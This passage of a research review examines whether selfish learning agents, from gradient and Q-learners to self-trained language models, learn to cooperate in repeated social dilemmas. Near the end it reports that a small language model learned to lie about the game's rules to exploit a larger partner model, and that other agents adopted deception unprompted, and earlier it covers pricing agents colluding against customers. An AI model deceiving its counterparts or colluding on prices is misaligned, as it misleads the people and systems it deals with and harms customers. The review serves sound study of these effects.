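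A selfish learner compares 0.5 with 0.25 and moves towards defection. It gets no credit for the later change in its partner. This is clearest near the threshold, where an agent that raises its degree of reciprocity from 0.49 to 0.51 makes its partner learn to cooperate more instead of less, but the agent's own gradient does not reflect this effect.

The partner is in the same position. Each would learn to cooperate if the other reciprocated enough, but neither has an incentive to reciprocate that much. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* that an agent's actions alter the experience its partner learns from, and so affect how the partner changes. The paper's method and other forms of opponent shaping take into account this influence, which ordinary learners miss.

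The formulas above imply that, for two identical copies, p and q change in the ratio q to 1 − p. With small learning steps, the pair therefore moves along a circle centred on TFT, the point where p = 1 and q = 0. This means the pair never gets closer to TFT, the strategy against which a learner would best learn to cooperate.

Two copies that start at (0.5, 0.5) move along this circle to about (0.29, 0). They still cooperate 29% of the time after the other copy cooperates, but never after it defects, so once both have defected, neither cooperates again. If players occasionally make mistakes, p then slowly falls to its minimum as well.

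Wolfe and Plotkin prove that identical copies that start below the threshold can never rise above it if the learning rate is small enough, which means at most 0.25 when b = 1 and c = 0.5. During learning, p and q never increase. The proof covers populations of any size whose members all start with the same strategy and learn at the same speed, but Wolfe and Plotkin find that large populations with varied learning rates can reach cooperation.

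The circles also show how often a pair of identical copies would escape if it started at a random point. The figures below assume very small steps and no mistakes.

| c/b | Random strategies above the threshold | Pairs reaching full cooperation | Pairs stalling in between | Pairs ending in defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 41% | 36% | 27% | 36% |
| 1/3 | 22% | 20% | 15% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 11% | 8% | 80% |
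| 0.75 | 3% | 3% | 2% | 95% |

The pairs in the fourth column drift to the threshold, where each player is indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and stay there, cooperating in fewer than half of all rounds. When c/b, the ratio of cooperation's cost to its benefit, is 0.5, four out of five pairs end up never cooperating, but when it is 0.1, full cooperation is as common as defection. So the mechanism makes defection likely, but how likely depends heavily on the payoffs and the starting point.

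### Does the argument survive richer strategies?

Strategies such as grim trigger and Pavlov need four probabilities instead of two. McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021), in *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, studied learners with four-probability strategies and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They sorted 1,000 players with random strategies into 500 fixed pairs, had each pair play repeated games averaging 10,000 rounds, and ran the experiment 100 times. Each learner followed its exact gradient, so errors in estimating the gradient can't explain the result.

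The average payoff settled slightly above 1, the payoff for mutual defection, though a few pairs reached the cooperative payoff of 3. The outcome changed completely when learners in one large population kept switching partners, which differs from training against one copy.

In a second experiment, reported in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022) used learners that did not use gradients. Each learner tried a randomly chosen strategy close to its current one and kept it if it earned more against the present partner. The experiment ran 100,000 pairs from random starting strategies, with b = 2 and c = 1, and each pair continued until neither player had accepted a change for 10,000 steps.

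About 6% of the pairs ended in mutual cooperation, and even fewer settled into taking turns. Most of the rest defected. When both players started as pure defectors, they never stopped defecting, whatever the ratio of benefit to cost.

These learners differ from a policy gradient agent in almost every other way, but they too judge a change only by whether it raises their own payoff against the partner as it is now. Ignoring how the partner might change therefore explains the defection better than any detail of the algorithm does. Random noise in the updates doesn't prevent defection, at least for two players. Wolfe and Plotkin added a little noise to every step, and an isolated pair still ended in mutual defection.

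The same selfish learners readily cooperate when it is in their own interest. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and their colleagues also tried a game in which cooperating earns more than defecting whatever the partner does, and more than 99% of pairs ended in mutual cooperation.

### A policy gradient test that starts from cooperation

The experiments described so far used exact payoffs. In the appendix to their Coins and Pong paper, Lerer and Peysakhovich report a test of agents that had to learn from the games they played. The agents remembered one round and used REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method that makes moves more likely if high reward followed them. Each game had a 5% chance of stopping after every round, so games lasted 20 rounds on average.

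Mutual cooperation gave each player 1, and mutual defection gave each 0. A player who defected on a cooperator got w, the temptation payoff, and the cooperator lost s. Lerer and Peysakhovich varied w but kept s at 1.5w, which made mutual cooperation the best outcome for the pair. They also started every game as if both players had just cooperated, which they call "the most optimistic possible setup".

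Cooperation was possible in these games. The agents could represent tit-for-tat, grim trigger and Pavlov. A 5% chance of stopping corresponds to a discount factor of 0.95, and grim trigger deters defection when the discount factor is at least (w − 1)/w, where w is the temptation. This threshold is 0.5 for w = 2 and reaches 0.95 at w = 20, so grim trigger deters defection for every temptation up to 20. Lerer and Peysakhovich add that people find cooperative strategies under similar conditions in laboratory experiments.

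The agents didn't robustly learn to cooperate in any true Prisoner's Dilemma (here, any game with w above 1). The friendly start only determines which situation the players respond to in the first round. A new policy that responds in much the same way to every situation has a degree of reciprocity near zero, so its partner learns to defect, as it would against a player that chooses by coin toss.

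In Lerer and Peysakhovich's game with w = 2, a lone cooperator loses 3, compared with 1 in a donation game with the same temptation and the same reward for mutual cooperation. Against a coin-tossing partner, a cooperator averages −1 and a defector +1 in their game. In the donation game the averages are 0 and +1, so the initial push towards defection is half as strong. Their test alone might therefore exaggerate how hard cooperation is to learn. However, even in the donation game, which has b = 2 and c = 1, only 6% of randomly started pairs reached mutual cooperation.

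Lerer and Peysakhovich give two different accounts of when cooperation succeeded. In the text, they say it succeeded when w was below 0, where cooperating is the better move whatever the partner does. In the figure caption, they say cooperating is the better move whatever the partner does when w = 0.5. Their payoffs show that the text is right about which games have this property. At w = 0.5, cooperating with a cooperator earns 1 instead of the 0.5 from defecting, but cooperating with a defector loses 0.75, while defecting would lose nothing.

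That game is a stag hunt, in which the best move is to do whatever the partner does. In a single round, cooperation is the better choice if the partner is more than 60% likely to cooperate. An agent that learns to cooperate at w = 0.5 has solved a coordination problem, with no temptation to defect against a cooperator. The discrepancy doesn't affect the result for true dilemmas, but it makes it less clear at what point learning starts to succeed.

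### Why evolution can do better

In simulations of evolution, cooperation often arises among players with strategies this simple. Lerer and Peysakhovich explain the difference with a thought experiment in which a few mutants play TFT in a population of defectors. A mutant that meets a defector loses only in the first round, then defects from then on. When two mutants meet, they cooperate throughout the game. If games are long enough, the gains from these rare meetings exceed the losses to defectors.

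Only a small share of mutants is needed. With b = 1, c = 0.5 and games of 20 rounds, a TFT player loses 0.5 in total to each defector it meets and earns 10 with another TFT player. A defector earns 1 from a TFT player and nothing from other defectors. If players meet at random, TFT players earn more on average than defectors once they make up more than 1/19 of the population, or about 5%. With games of 100 rounds, about 1% is enough.

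A learner paired with one defector has no such opportunity. If it tries TFT, it loses out in the first round and has no other TFT player to meet. In self-play, its copy would adopt the same change, but the update doesn't account for this.

Evolution's advantage is modest. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* calculates that the descendants of a single TFT mutant among defectors in a population of 100 take over with a probability of 0.013, compared with 0.01 for a mutant that is no better or worse than the others. Even if TFT takes over, pure cooperators can easily replace it because they avoid its cycles of retaliation, and defectors can then exploit the pure cooperators.

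The advantage also depends on mutants that differ sharply from everyone else. LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, study evolution by tiny mutations in a population where almost everyone plays the same strategy. A mutant spreads if it earns more against the residents than they earn against one another. While it is rare, it almost never meets another mutant like itself, and two such mutants would gain very little from each other. The population then moves along the gradient of the mutant's own payoff with the partner's strategy held fixed, which is the same direction in which selfish self-play moves two identical copies.

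LaPorte and colleagues followed this process from 6,561 evenly spaced starting strategies with one round of memory, in a game where the benefit of cooperation was ten times its cost. Evolution initially lowered all four probabilities of cooperating for half of these strategies and raised all four for 22%.

| Where the population ended up | Starting points | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 1,835 | 28% |
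| Full defection | 1,375 | 21% |
| Another point where some probability reached 0 or 1 | 2,964 | 45% |
| An equalizer strategy | 387 | 6% |

Each calculation stopped as soon as any probability reached 0 or 1, so the populations in the third row might have changed further. Even so, more starting points led to full cooperation than to full defection. When a player gives up this little by cooperating, its partner needs to reciprocate only slightly to make cooperation worthwhile, and many starting strategies already reciprocate that much.

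## When does self-play find cooperation?

Selfish self-play sometimes leads to cooperation. When a cooperator gives up a tenth of what its partner gains, about a third of identical pairs of gradient learners end up cooperating fully. Q-learning agents, which keep a table of estimates instead of adjusting probabilities, can do better. Bertrand and colleagues proved that such an agent can start from constant defection and learn to cooperate with its own copy. The proof holds only under fairly narrow conditions, and the cooperation can break down when the agent meets a different partner.

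### What memory makes possible

An agent with no memory of past play can't punish a defection. Bertrand and colleagues, reviewing earlier work on Q-learners without memory, report that these learners have no equilibrium in which cooperating has a higher estimated value than defecting. With some payoffs and exploration rates, the learners stay near the point where the two estimates are equal and cooperate part of the time, but neither deters the other from defecting.

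Memory adds ways to cooperate, but defection remains an equilibrium. An agent that remembers one round has 16 deterministic policies. A policy is a fixed point of self-play if an agent using it against a copy of itself would estimate that each move the policy prescribes is the better one. Only three policies can be fixed points: always defect, grim trigger (here, cooperating only if both players cooperated in the last round) and Pavlov. The two cooperative policies are fixed points only if the players are patient enough, while always defect is one at any level of patience.

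Tit-for-tat (TFT) isn't a fixed point, for the same reason that it generally isn't subgame perfect. Exploration keeps producing accidental defections, and the agent learns to forgive them instead of punishing them as TFT would.

Grim trigger passes the test, but one exploratory defection ends its cooperation until both players happen to cooperate in the same round. Pavlov recovers without this coincidence, so Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) count only Pavlov as robustly cooperative in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*.

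### From constant defection to Pavlov

Bertrand and colleagues set their payoffs with a single number g between 1 and 2. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2g, and mutual defection gives each 2. A player who defects on a cooperator gets 2 + g, and the cooperator gets g. Their main experiments use g = 1.8 and a discount factor of 0.6, so the four payoffs are 3.6, 2, 3.8 and 1.8. This is a donation game with a cost of 0.2 and a benefit of 1.8, plus 2 points for each player in every round. Because the cost is small relative to the benefit, Pavlov is an equilibrium at any discount factor above 0.125.

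The agent starts as a pure defector and passes through a policy called lose-shift, which cooperates only after both players have defected. The table shows the sequence without exploration.

| Policy | What the two copies do | Which estimate changes |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Defect in every round | Defecting after mutual defection falls towards 5 |
| Lose-shift | Alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection | Defecting after mutual cooperation falls towards 6.5 |
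| Pavlov | Cooperate in every round | Cooperating after mutual cooperation rises towards 9 |

Two constant defectors each earn 2 a round, for a discounted total of 5 at this discount factor. If the agent's starting estimate for cooperating after mutual defection is above 5, defecting will eventually look worse and the agent will try cooperating. Its estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation must also start above 6.5, or the agent gets stuck at lose-shift.

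Researchers call such starting values optimistic because they exceed what the agent could earn. Against a constant defector, cooperating once and then defecting is worth only 4.8, so an agent with accurate estimates would never stop defecting.

Bertrand and colleagues suggest first training the agent on random play to get optimistic starting values. A random partner cooperates half the time, so the estimates settle at 7.25 for defecting and 7.05 for cooperating in every situation. Both are well above the 5 that two defectors can earn, so once the copies start defecting on each other, the estimate for defecting soon drops below the one for cooperating. With a step size of 0.1 and no exploration, an agent with these starting values reaches Pavlov after nine rounds.

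### Why sharing one table matters

The two copies use the same table, and after mutual cooperation or mutual defection they are in the same situation, so they make the same move unless one of them explores. When the agent first tries cooperating, its partner does too, so the agent earns 3.6 instead of the 1.8 it would get against a defector. It therefore compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection and never learns what it could gain by defecting alone.

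This has much the same effect as testing a changed policy against a copy with the same change. An ordinary policy gradient update doesn't test the policy this way. One network can play both sides in policy gradient training too, but each side draws its move at random, so in some rounds only one side defects. The agent learns from those rounds that defecting earns more reward.

Exploration also produces such rounds in Q-learning, and Bertrand and colleagues' guarantee is weaker when the agent explores. If the step size and exploration rate are small enough, the agent reaches either Pavlov or lose-shift with high probability, but two lose-shift players cooperate only every second round.

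A small step size and a small exploration rate together made cooperation likely in tests of many combinations of the two, with 100 runs of 2,000 rounds for each combination. When the agent chose the move with the lower estimate 20% of the time, it never learned to cooperate.

They attribute this failure to Pavlov no longer being a fixed point at that rate, but by their own equations it still is. Defecting against a Pavlov partner gains 0.2 immediately but loses about 0.32 in later rounds. Pavlov stops being a fixed point only when the rate reaches about 25%. More likely, frequent random moves lower the agent's optimistic estimates before it learns Pavlov.

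Bertrand and colleagues also replaced the table with a small neural network. They trained it against a random player for 500 iterations and then against itself, while reducing the exploration rate from 50% to 1%. It reached Pavlov after about 6,000 iterations. They report only five runs, which show that a network can follow the same path to Pavlov but are too few to estimate how often it would.

In all these experiments, the cost of cooperating was small relative to the benefit. Bertrand and colleagues varied g from 1.75 to 1.9, which puts the cost between a seventh and a nineteenth of the benefit, and agents learned to cooperate faster when the cost was lower. If the cost were half the benefit, as in most of the gradient examples above, Pavlov wouldn't be an equilibrium for any player who discounts the future, and the proof wouldn't apply.

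### Two learners with separate tables

Bertrand and colleagues call the shared table the main limitation of their analysis. Barfuss and Meylahn studied two agents that each keep their own table. The agents used Expected SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning that accounts for the agent's own exploration when estimating future rewards. Mutual cooperation gave each agent a reward of 1, and mutual defection gave each 0. In one of the two versions they tested, an agent that defected on a cooperator received 1.5 and the cooperator received −0.2.

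With these payoffs, their formula gives a minimum discount factor for Pavlov of about 0.51 when agents move at random 1% of the time. The minimum rises to 0.60 at 10% and 0.93 at 30%. Constant defection is stable at every setting.

Even when Pavlov is stable, the agents may not reach it. How often they do depends on how they learn.

| How the agents learn | Share that reaches Pavlov |
|---|---|
| Each jumps straight to its best response | At most 1.6% |
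| Small steps, with perfect information about the partner's policy | At most 40–50% |
| Steps based on the rounds actually played | 80% or more |

The second and third rows apply to patient agents (discount factor 0.99) with suitable learning settings. With perfect information, more than half of the starting points led to constant defection if either the step size or the exploration rate was above about 0.1.

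Surprisingly, less accurate learning produces more cooperation. A learner that works from a limited sample of rounds sometimes misjudges which move is better, and the mistake can push it out of one equilibrium and towards another. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest, but have not proved, that such errors dislodge agents from constant defection and grim trigger more easily than from Pavlov. In their simulations, the share of pairs playing Pavlov kept rising, while the shares playing the other two rose and then fell.

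This learning is also slow. Agents that updated after every round took around a million rounds to reach high levels of cooperation, while agents that collected several thousand rounds before each update needed about 100,000. Barfuss and Meylahn think a 1996 experiment by Sandholm and Crites found little cooperation between two learners partly because its trials were too short.

Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, found less cooperation among separate Q-learners. Each player got 25 when both defected. When only one defected, the defector got 50 and the cooperator got 12. They set the payoff for mutual cooperation at 32, 40 or 48 and used discount factors from 0.5 to 0.95, with 1,000 runs for each combination. In their main setup, exploration faded during training, and average cooperation never rose above 60%. Cooperation appeared only where grim trigger was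 an equilibrium, and even there it was sometimes close to zero.

Some of the learned policies weren't fixed points. With one round of memory, the most common policies learned were always defect, Pavlov, tit-for-tat and lose-shift, while grim trigger almost never appeared. Tit-for-tat can persist because exploration eventually stops, after which two cooperating tit-for-tat players never reach the situations in which punishing would be a mistake.

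Lose-shift was the most common policy when players were patient and the payoff for mutual cooperation was 48. Two lose-shift players alternate between payoffs of 48 and 25, averaging 36.5. They learned this pattern together during training, but it isn't an equilibrium, because either could earn more by defecting when the other cooperates. Lose-shift became so common that raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.95 reduced average cooperation.

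When agents explored more before exploration faded, Pavlov became the most common policy in the games with the higher cooperation payoffs and discount factors. At a discount factor of 0.95, agents with one round of memory cooperated slightly more than people did when mutual cooperation paid 40 or 48, but 49 percentage points less when it paid 32. The equilibrium thresholds help explain this difference. Pavlov can't be an equilibrium when mutual cooperation pays 32, because it would require a discount factor of 18/7, which is greater than 1.

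Longer memory didn't reliably increase cooperation. In the main setup, agents that remembered two rounds cooperated 3 percentage points less, on average, than agents that remembered one, and agents that remembered three cooperated 7 points less. Across all learning settings, agents with longer memories cooperated slightly more, by about 1 point or less.

### When cooperation means higher prices

Economists study the same learning process because sellers also face a social dilemma. Each can win customers by undercutting its rivals, but all earn more if they cooperate by keeping prices high, which is collusion against their customers. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes simulations published by Calvano and colleagues in 2020 as the standard evidence that Q-learning sellers can keep prices above the competitive level without communicating.

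Calvano and colleagues found that when one seller cut its price, its rival cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to high prices. They interpreted the rival's price cut as punishment, the kind a conditional cooperator uses. If they were right, selfish learners had learned to deter defection in a game much more complex than the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment and found the same pattern of price cuts and recovery. They then stopped learning in the agents and examined the finished policies. The punishments deterred only price cuts that no profit-maximising seller would choose. High prices lasted because the agents never tried the profitable cuts, much as two greedy copies with a shared table never try defecting alone.

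Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, studied sellers that used a different learning method, actor-critic, which trains a policy alongside a separate estimate of its value. These sellers could reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods. In 36% of simulations, they learned real deterrence, with punishments that made every one-period deviation unprofitable. In the others, a seller could gain by deviating, but typically only by hundredths of a percent.

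*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that high prices can arise even without any attempt at punishment, when sellers estimate demand with a faulty model and then choose the price that looks best. We therefore can't tell from a high price or a high rate of cooperation whether an agent would respond to a partner who cheats.

Bertrand and colleagues cite some evidence from real markets, a study of German petrol stations in which adopting pricing software raised profit margins only where several competitors used it. This is consistent with the programs learning to keep prices high together, but the study didn't identify the policies they learned.

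### Populations that learn at different speeds

Gradient learners can also escape defection if many of them learn together. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 learners, each of which started with a random policy and adjusted it to earn more against the whole population. As before, b = 1 and c = 0.5, and a policy consists of p (returning cooperation) and q (forgiving defection).

The population ended in constant defection when every agent had a learning rate of 0.2, but it approached generous tit-for-tat when learning rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39 with the same average. Agents then earned close to 0.5 a round, the payoff for full mutual cooperation.

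Cooperation emerges because some agents learn slowly. At first, playing against the population drives every agent towards lower p and q. Fast learners soon become near-defectors, while slow learners have hardly changed. By then, most partners are defecting, and against a defector an agent mainly learns to stop forgiving. The slow learners that began with a high p therefore stop forgiving defection but still return cooperation, which makes them close to TFT.

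A few strong reciprocators can shift the whole population toward cooperation. Two of them cooperate for long stretches once one starts, so each has a lot to gain from reciprocating more. As they move closer to TFT, they also give less reciprocal agents an incentive to do the same. Once enough partners exceed the c/b threshold, forgiving defection also raises an agent's payoff, and the population moves on to generous TFT.

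With equal learning rates, the population reached the unforgiving stage with a higher average p but a lower maximum, so its most reciprocal members weren't reciprocal enough to start the recovery. Wolfe and Plotkin changed the learning rates once the populations had reached this stage and confirmed that it decides the outcome. The population that had learned at varied rates still reached cooperation when they gave everyone the same low rate, and the population that had learned at equal rates still ended in defection when they gave it varied rates.

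Variation in learning rates also helps a cooperative population recover from disturbances. Wolfe and Plotkin took populations of 250 generous TFT players and slightly changed the policies of a random share of them. Populations with varied learning rates returned to full reciprocity in all 500 trials, while those with equal rates never did in another 500.

When agents have different learning rates, cooperation is easier to predict in large populations than in small ones. Among 1,000 agents, the benefit-to-cost ratio and the spread of learning rates almost completely determined whether cooperation emerged, while among ten agents the outcome depended much more on chance.

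In a population, random noise can have the same effect as varied learning rates. When Wolfe and Plotkin added noise to every update, a population with equal rates also ended up near generous TFT. Of 1,000 isolated pairs with noise, 98.9% still fell below 5% cooperation within 1,240 steps, and the rest stayed near full cooperation. However, the noise in the pairs was at most a tenth as large as in the populations, so the number of players wasn't the only difference between the tests.

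Barfuss and Meylahn's isolated pairs did benefit from noise, but they were Q-learners rather than gradient learners. A Q-learner can switch from never cooperating in some situation to almost always cooperating there when its estimated value of cooperating overtakes that of defecting. Two Q-learners can therefore reach mutual cooperation by switching at about the same time. A gradient learner must get there through many small changes, each of which has to increase its reward against its current partner. Wolfe and Plotkin's two-number policies also can't represent Pavlov.

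### When one policy is harder to carry out

In the games discussed so far, cooperating and defecting are equally easy because the agent just picks a move. In richer environments, an agent must also learn how to carry out either policy. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) showed in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* that the difficulty of doing so can determine which policy the agent learns. They trained pairs of independent deep Q-learning agents in two games.

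In Gathering, two players collect apples worth 1 point each. A player can fire a beam at the other, and two hits remove the target from the game for a while. Firing earns no points directly, but a player can collect apples undisturbed while its rival is away. Agents learned to fire often when apples were scarce and removed players stayed out for a long time. When apples were plentiful, they rarely fired.

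In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. One wolf can catch it alone, but both earn more if they are close together when they catch it. Cooperating wolves learned either to meet first and hunt together or to find the prey and wait for the other wolf.

Leibo and colleagues took cooperative and aggressive policies trained under different conditions in two games, Gathering and Wolfpack, and had them play each other. Both games could produce the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, but larger neural networks made agents more likely to defect in Gathering and less likely to defect in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain that defecting is harder in Gathering, where an agent must aim at a moving rival, while cooperating is harder in Wolfpack, where two agents must coordinate.

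By this reasoning, Coins favours defection, because only a cooperator has to take account of a coin's colour. A payoff table doesn't show this difference, so self-play may reach different results in two games with the same payoffs.

More patient agents were more likely to defect in both games, whereas patience makes cooperation easier to sustain in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In Gathering, removing a rival takes time and benefits the agent only later, so a patient agent has more reason to do it. The agents also saw only their current view and had no record of their partner's past behaviour. A peaceful agent in Gathering may have had little to gain from fighting, so its behaviour isn't evidence that it had learned to reward cooperation.

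### Does the cooperation carry over to other partners?

An agent that has learned Pavlov in self-play cooperates well with its copy. With a different conditional cooperator, a single mistake can end cooperation. This happens, for example, when Pavlov and TFT are cooperating, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and Pavlov defects once by accident.

| Round | Pavlov's move | TFT's move | Pavlov's payoff | TFT's payoff |
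|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | D | C | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | D | D | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | C | D | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | D | C | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | D | D | 1 | 1 |

In the round after the accident, Pavlov defects again because the two moves differed, and TFT copies Pavlov's first defection. Because both defected, Pavlov then cooperates, while TFT copies Pavlov's second defection. The moves differ again, so in round 3 Pavlov defects, and TFT cooperates, copying Pavlov's previous move. These are the same moves as in the accident, so the cycle repeats.

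Without another accident, the pair never returns to mutual cooperation. Each player averages 2 a round instead of 3, even though both policies are designed to restore cooperation. If accidents keep happening, however rarely, some end the cycle and others restart it. Mutual cooperation then occurs in only a quarter of rounds, and each player averages 2.25.

The next table shows what one accidental defection by Pavlov leads to with other partners, as long-run averages.

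| Partner | Pavlov earns | Partner earns |
|---|---|---|
| Another Pavlov player | 3 | 3 |
| TFT | 2 | 2 |
| Grim trigger | 0.5 | 3 |
| Pure defector | 0.5 | 3 |
| Pure cooperator | 5 | 0 |

After an accidental defection, grim trigger defects forever and exploits Pavlov every second round, just as a pure defector does. Pavlov, in turn, exploits a pure cooperator, because once it defects by accident and earns 5, it keeps defecting.

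Pavlov loses much less to a pure defector under Bertrand and colleagues' payoffs. It alternates between 1.8 and 2, averaging only 0.1 a round less than if it always defected. The defector averages 2.9, well below the 3.6 it could get by cooperating with Pavlov. But after an accident in a game with TFT, Pavlov still averages about 2.5 instead of 3.6.

Self-play doesn't train Pavlov with these partners, because both copies recover from an accident in the same way. The mismatch would matter for an agent that deals with people, who rarely play Pavlov. In Kasberger and colleagues' laboratory experiments, which used high discount factors, policies of the TFT and grim trigger types accounted for 83% to 95% of the estimated strategies.

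An agent that kept learning after training could adapt to such partners, but at the speeds Barfuss and Meylahn report, it might need 100,000 rounds or more. They warn that, for practical use, an algorithm that cooperates in self-play must also learn in a reasonable time and play sensibly against the many other algorithms already in use.

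## Do language models trained by self-play also learn to defect?

Most of the learners so far started from random policies. Language models start with behavior learned from human writing and from later training to follow instructions and be helpful, so a model that already cooperates might continue to do so. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested this by training four small models through selfish self-play in three games, and all four learned to defect.

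### How cooperative are language models to begin with?

In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, the model that Piche and colleagues used most, cooperated in every round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, whether or not it kept the same partner. People cooperated in 56.1% of rounds with a fixed partner and in 28.5% when partners changed. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) also reports high cooperation rates, which barely moved when the chance of another round or the reward for cooperating changed.

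Not every model cooperates this readily. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were more cooperative than people, while GPT-4 defected for good after the other player defected once, a strategy called grim trigger. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) describes models that cooperate first, retaliate and forgive, but it doesn't name the models, so the finding is hard to use.

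Piche and colleagues credit careful post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on text, with giving models human-like social norms. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that post-training can also reduce cooperation. It tested seven model families at three stages: after the initial training on text, after training on example answers, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played one another for 200 rounds. In a three-player donation game with the last forty rounds visible, models cooperated about 54% of the time after the first stage, 13–16% after the second, and 9–12% after the third.

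The 54% hardly changed when cooperation became more or less worthwhile, so those models may have been choosing almost at random. The later models had at least learned to react to the game. In one model family, further reinforcement learning for following instructions raised cooperation again, so the effect of post-training depends on what it rewards.

### Three dilemmas played in text

The first game Piche and colleagues use is the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt leaves out the game's name and labels the two moves A and B, which makes it harder for a model to repeat text about the dilemma from its training data.

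In Split No-Comm, two players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 points apiece to a player, and both players can see all the values. At least one kind is worth more to one player than to the other. The players simultaneously state how many of each kind they want. If their claims for a kind exceed the supply, each gets a share proportional to its claim, so players who both claim all ten hats get five each. Cooperating means leaving an item to the player who values it more.

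Trust-and-Split adds conversation. The players divide ten coins, and each receives a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. Coins are worth 10 points each to the player with the winning hand and 1 point each to the other. Each player sends one message, then both claim a share of the coins. The game reveals hands and claims before the next round, so a player can find out if its partner lied and then retaliate.

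In the two splitting games, the player with the losing hand gives up little by cooperating. When both players claim all ten coins, each gets five. If the player with the losing hand instead claimed none, it would give up 5 points in total and its partner would gain 50, a ratio of one to ten. In the earlier calculation for gradient learners in the donation game, 36% of identical pairs with random starting strategies reached full cooperation at that ratio.

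### How the models learned

The training method, multi-agent GRPO (group relative policy optimization), adapts policy gradients to language models. Copies of the model play a group of games that share the same random draws, such as the same hands in Trust-and-Split, so the results differ only because of what the players wrote. For each turn, the algorithm adds up the points a player earned from then until the end of the game, giving later rounds slightly less weight. It then subtracts the average of this total across the other games in the group. Training makes everything the player wrote in that turn more likely if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative.

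Training rewards each copy only for its own points. As with small networks, the update treats the partner as fixed, although the partner is about to change too.

Piche and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the model's original ones unchanged. This kept the computation manageable. A run took about six hours on one high-end graphics processor for the Prisoner's Dilemma and about 48 hours for Trust-and-Split. The models were Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B, where the number before "B" is the approximate size in billions of parameters.

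The games always lasted ten rounds, but this fixed length doesn't explain the defection. A known last round can undermine cooperation by itself, but Piche and colleagues saw no difference when they made the length random. Advantage Alignment, a method that takes the partner's learning into account, produced cooperation in the same ten-round games.

### From cooperation to greed

The table shows average points per round. The first two columns of figures follow from the rules of the games.

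| Game | Both cooperate | Both are greedy | After selfish self-play | With earlier copies as partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Split No-Comm | 127.5 | 82.5 | about 82.5 | 83.5 |
| Trust-and-Split | 50 | 27.5 | 27.5 | 29.0 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all the models began above 1 point a round and drifted down to it. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models briefly earned more than they would from greedy play, then fell back to the greedy level. The Llama and Gemma models started with low scores and went straight to greedy play, so from their scores alone it would have looked as if the training was working.

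The last column comes from three runs per game in which the agent played stored earlier versions of itself in half its matches, on average. These runs also ended in greedy play. Older copies add variety, but each update still treats the partner as fixed.

In Split No-Comm, the trained agents claim all of every item, including those worth only 1 point to them. In Trust-and-Split, they truthfully state their hand and then claim all ten coins. Lying would gain them nothing, because both players claim every coin whatever they hear.

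The gradient analysis of the donation game suggests why starting out cooperative doesn't help. A pure cooperator's degree of reciprocity is zero, and on the square of strategies it is as far from tit-for-tat (TFT) as a pure defector is. Two identical copies taking small selfish steps move along the circle around TFT that passes through both, from full cooperation to full defection. This is only an analogy, because a language model can follow far more complicated strategies than two probabilities can describe, but the course of training fits it.

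### Exploiting a partner that doesn't learn

Piche and colleagues also trained Qwen 2.5 7B against partners whose weights stayed fixed, including GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model, run at low reasoning effort. Averaged over three runs of Trust-and-Split, Qwen did badly at first. After about 50 training steps, it began to gain at GPT-OSS-120B's expense, and the gap between them widened.

Qwen did this partly by misstating the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock, so the coins were worth more to it and GPT-OSS-120B should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B went along with this, so a lie that had been useless in self-play now benefited Qwen. In an example that Piche and colleagues print, GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning covered the arithmetic but not whether Qwen might be deceiving it.

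Defecting gained the agents little, though. An agent that got every coin in every round would average 55 points, only 5 more than under mutual cooperation, while its partner would fall from 50 to 0. Selfish training still favors defection because it rewards each agent only for its own points.

A run against GPT-5 nano had the same result after about 150 steps. This is much weaker evidence because access to the model was costly and limited, which allowed only one run. Both partners date from August 2025, and GPT-5 nano is the smallest model of its generation. With more reasoning, either might have noticed that scissors don't beat rock. The tests show that a small model can find such a weakness by trial and error, but not how often current models at full reasoning effort would be fooled.

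Deception can also emerge without weight updates of this kind. *Evolving Deception* (2026) reports that language-model agents competing in a bidding game gradually adopted deceptive strategies as they refined their own behaviour, although nobody had prompted them to deceive.

### When selfish training or selection helps

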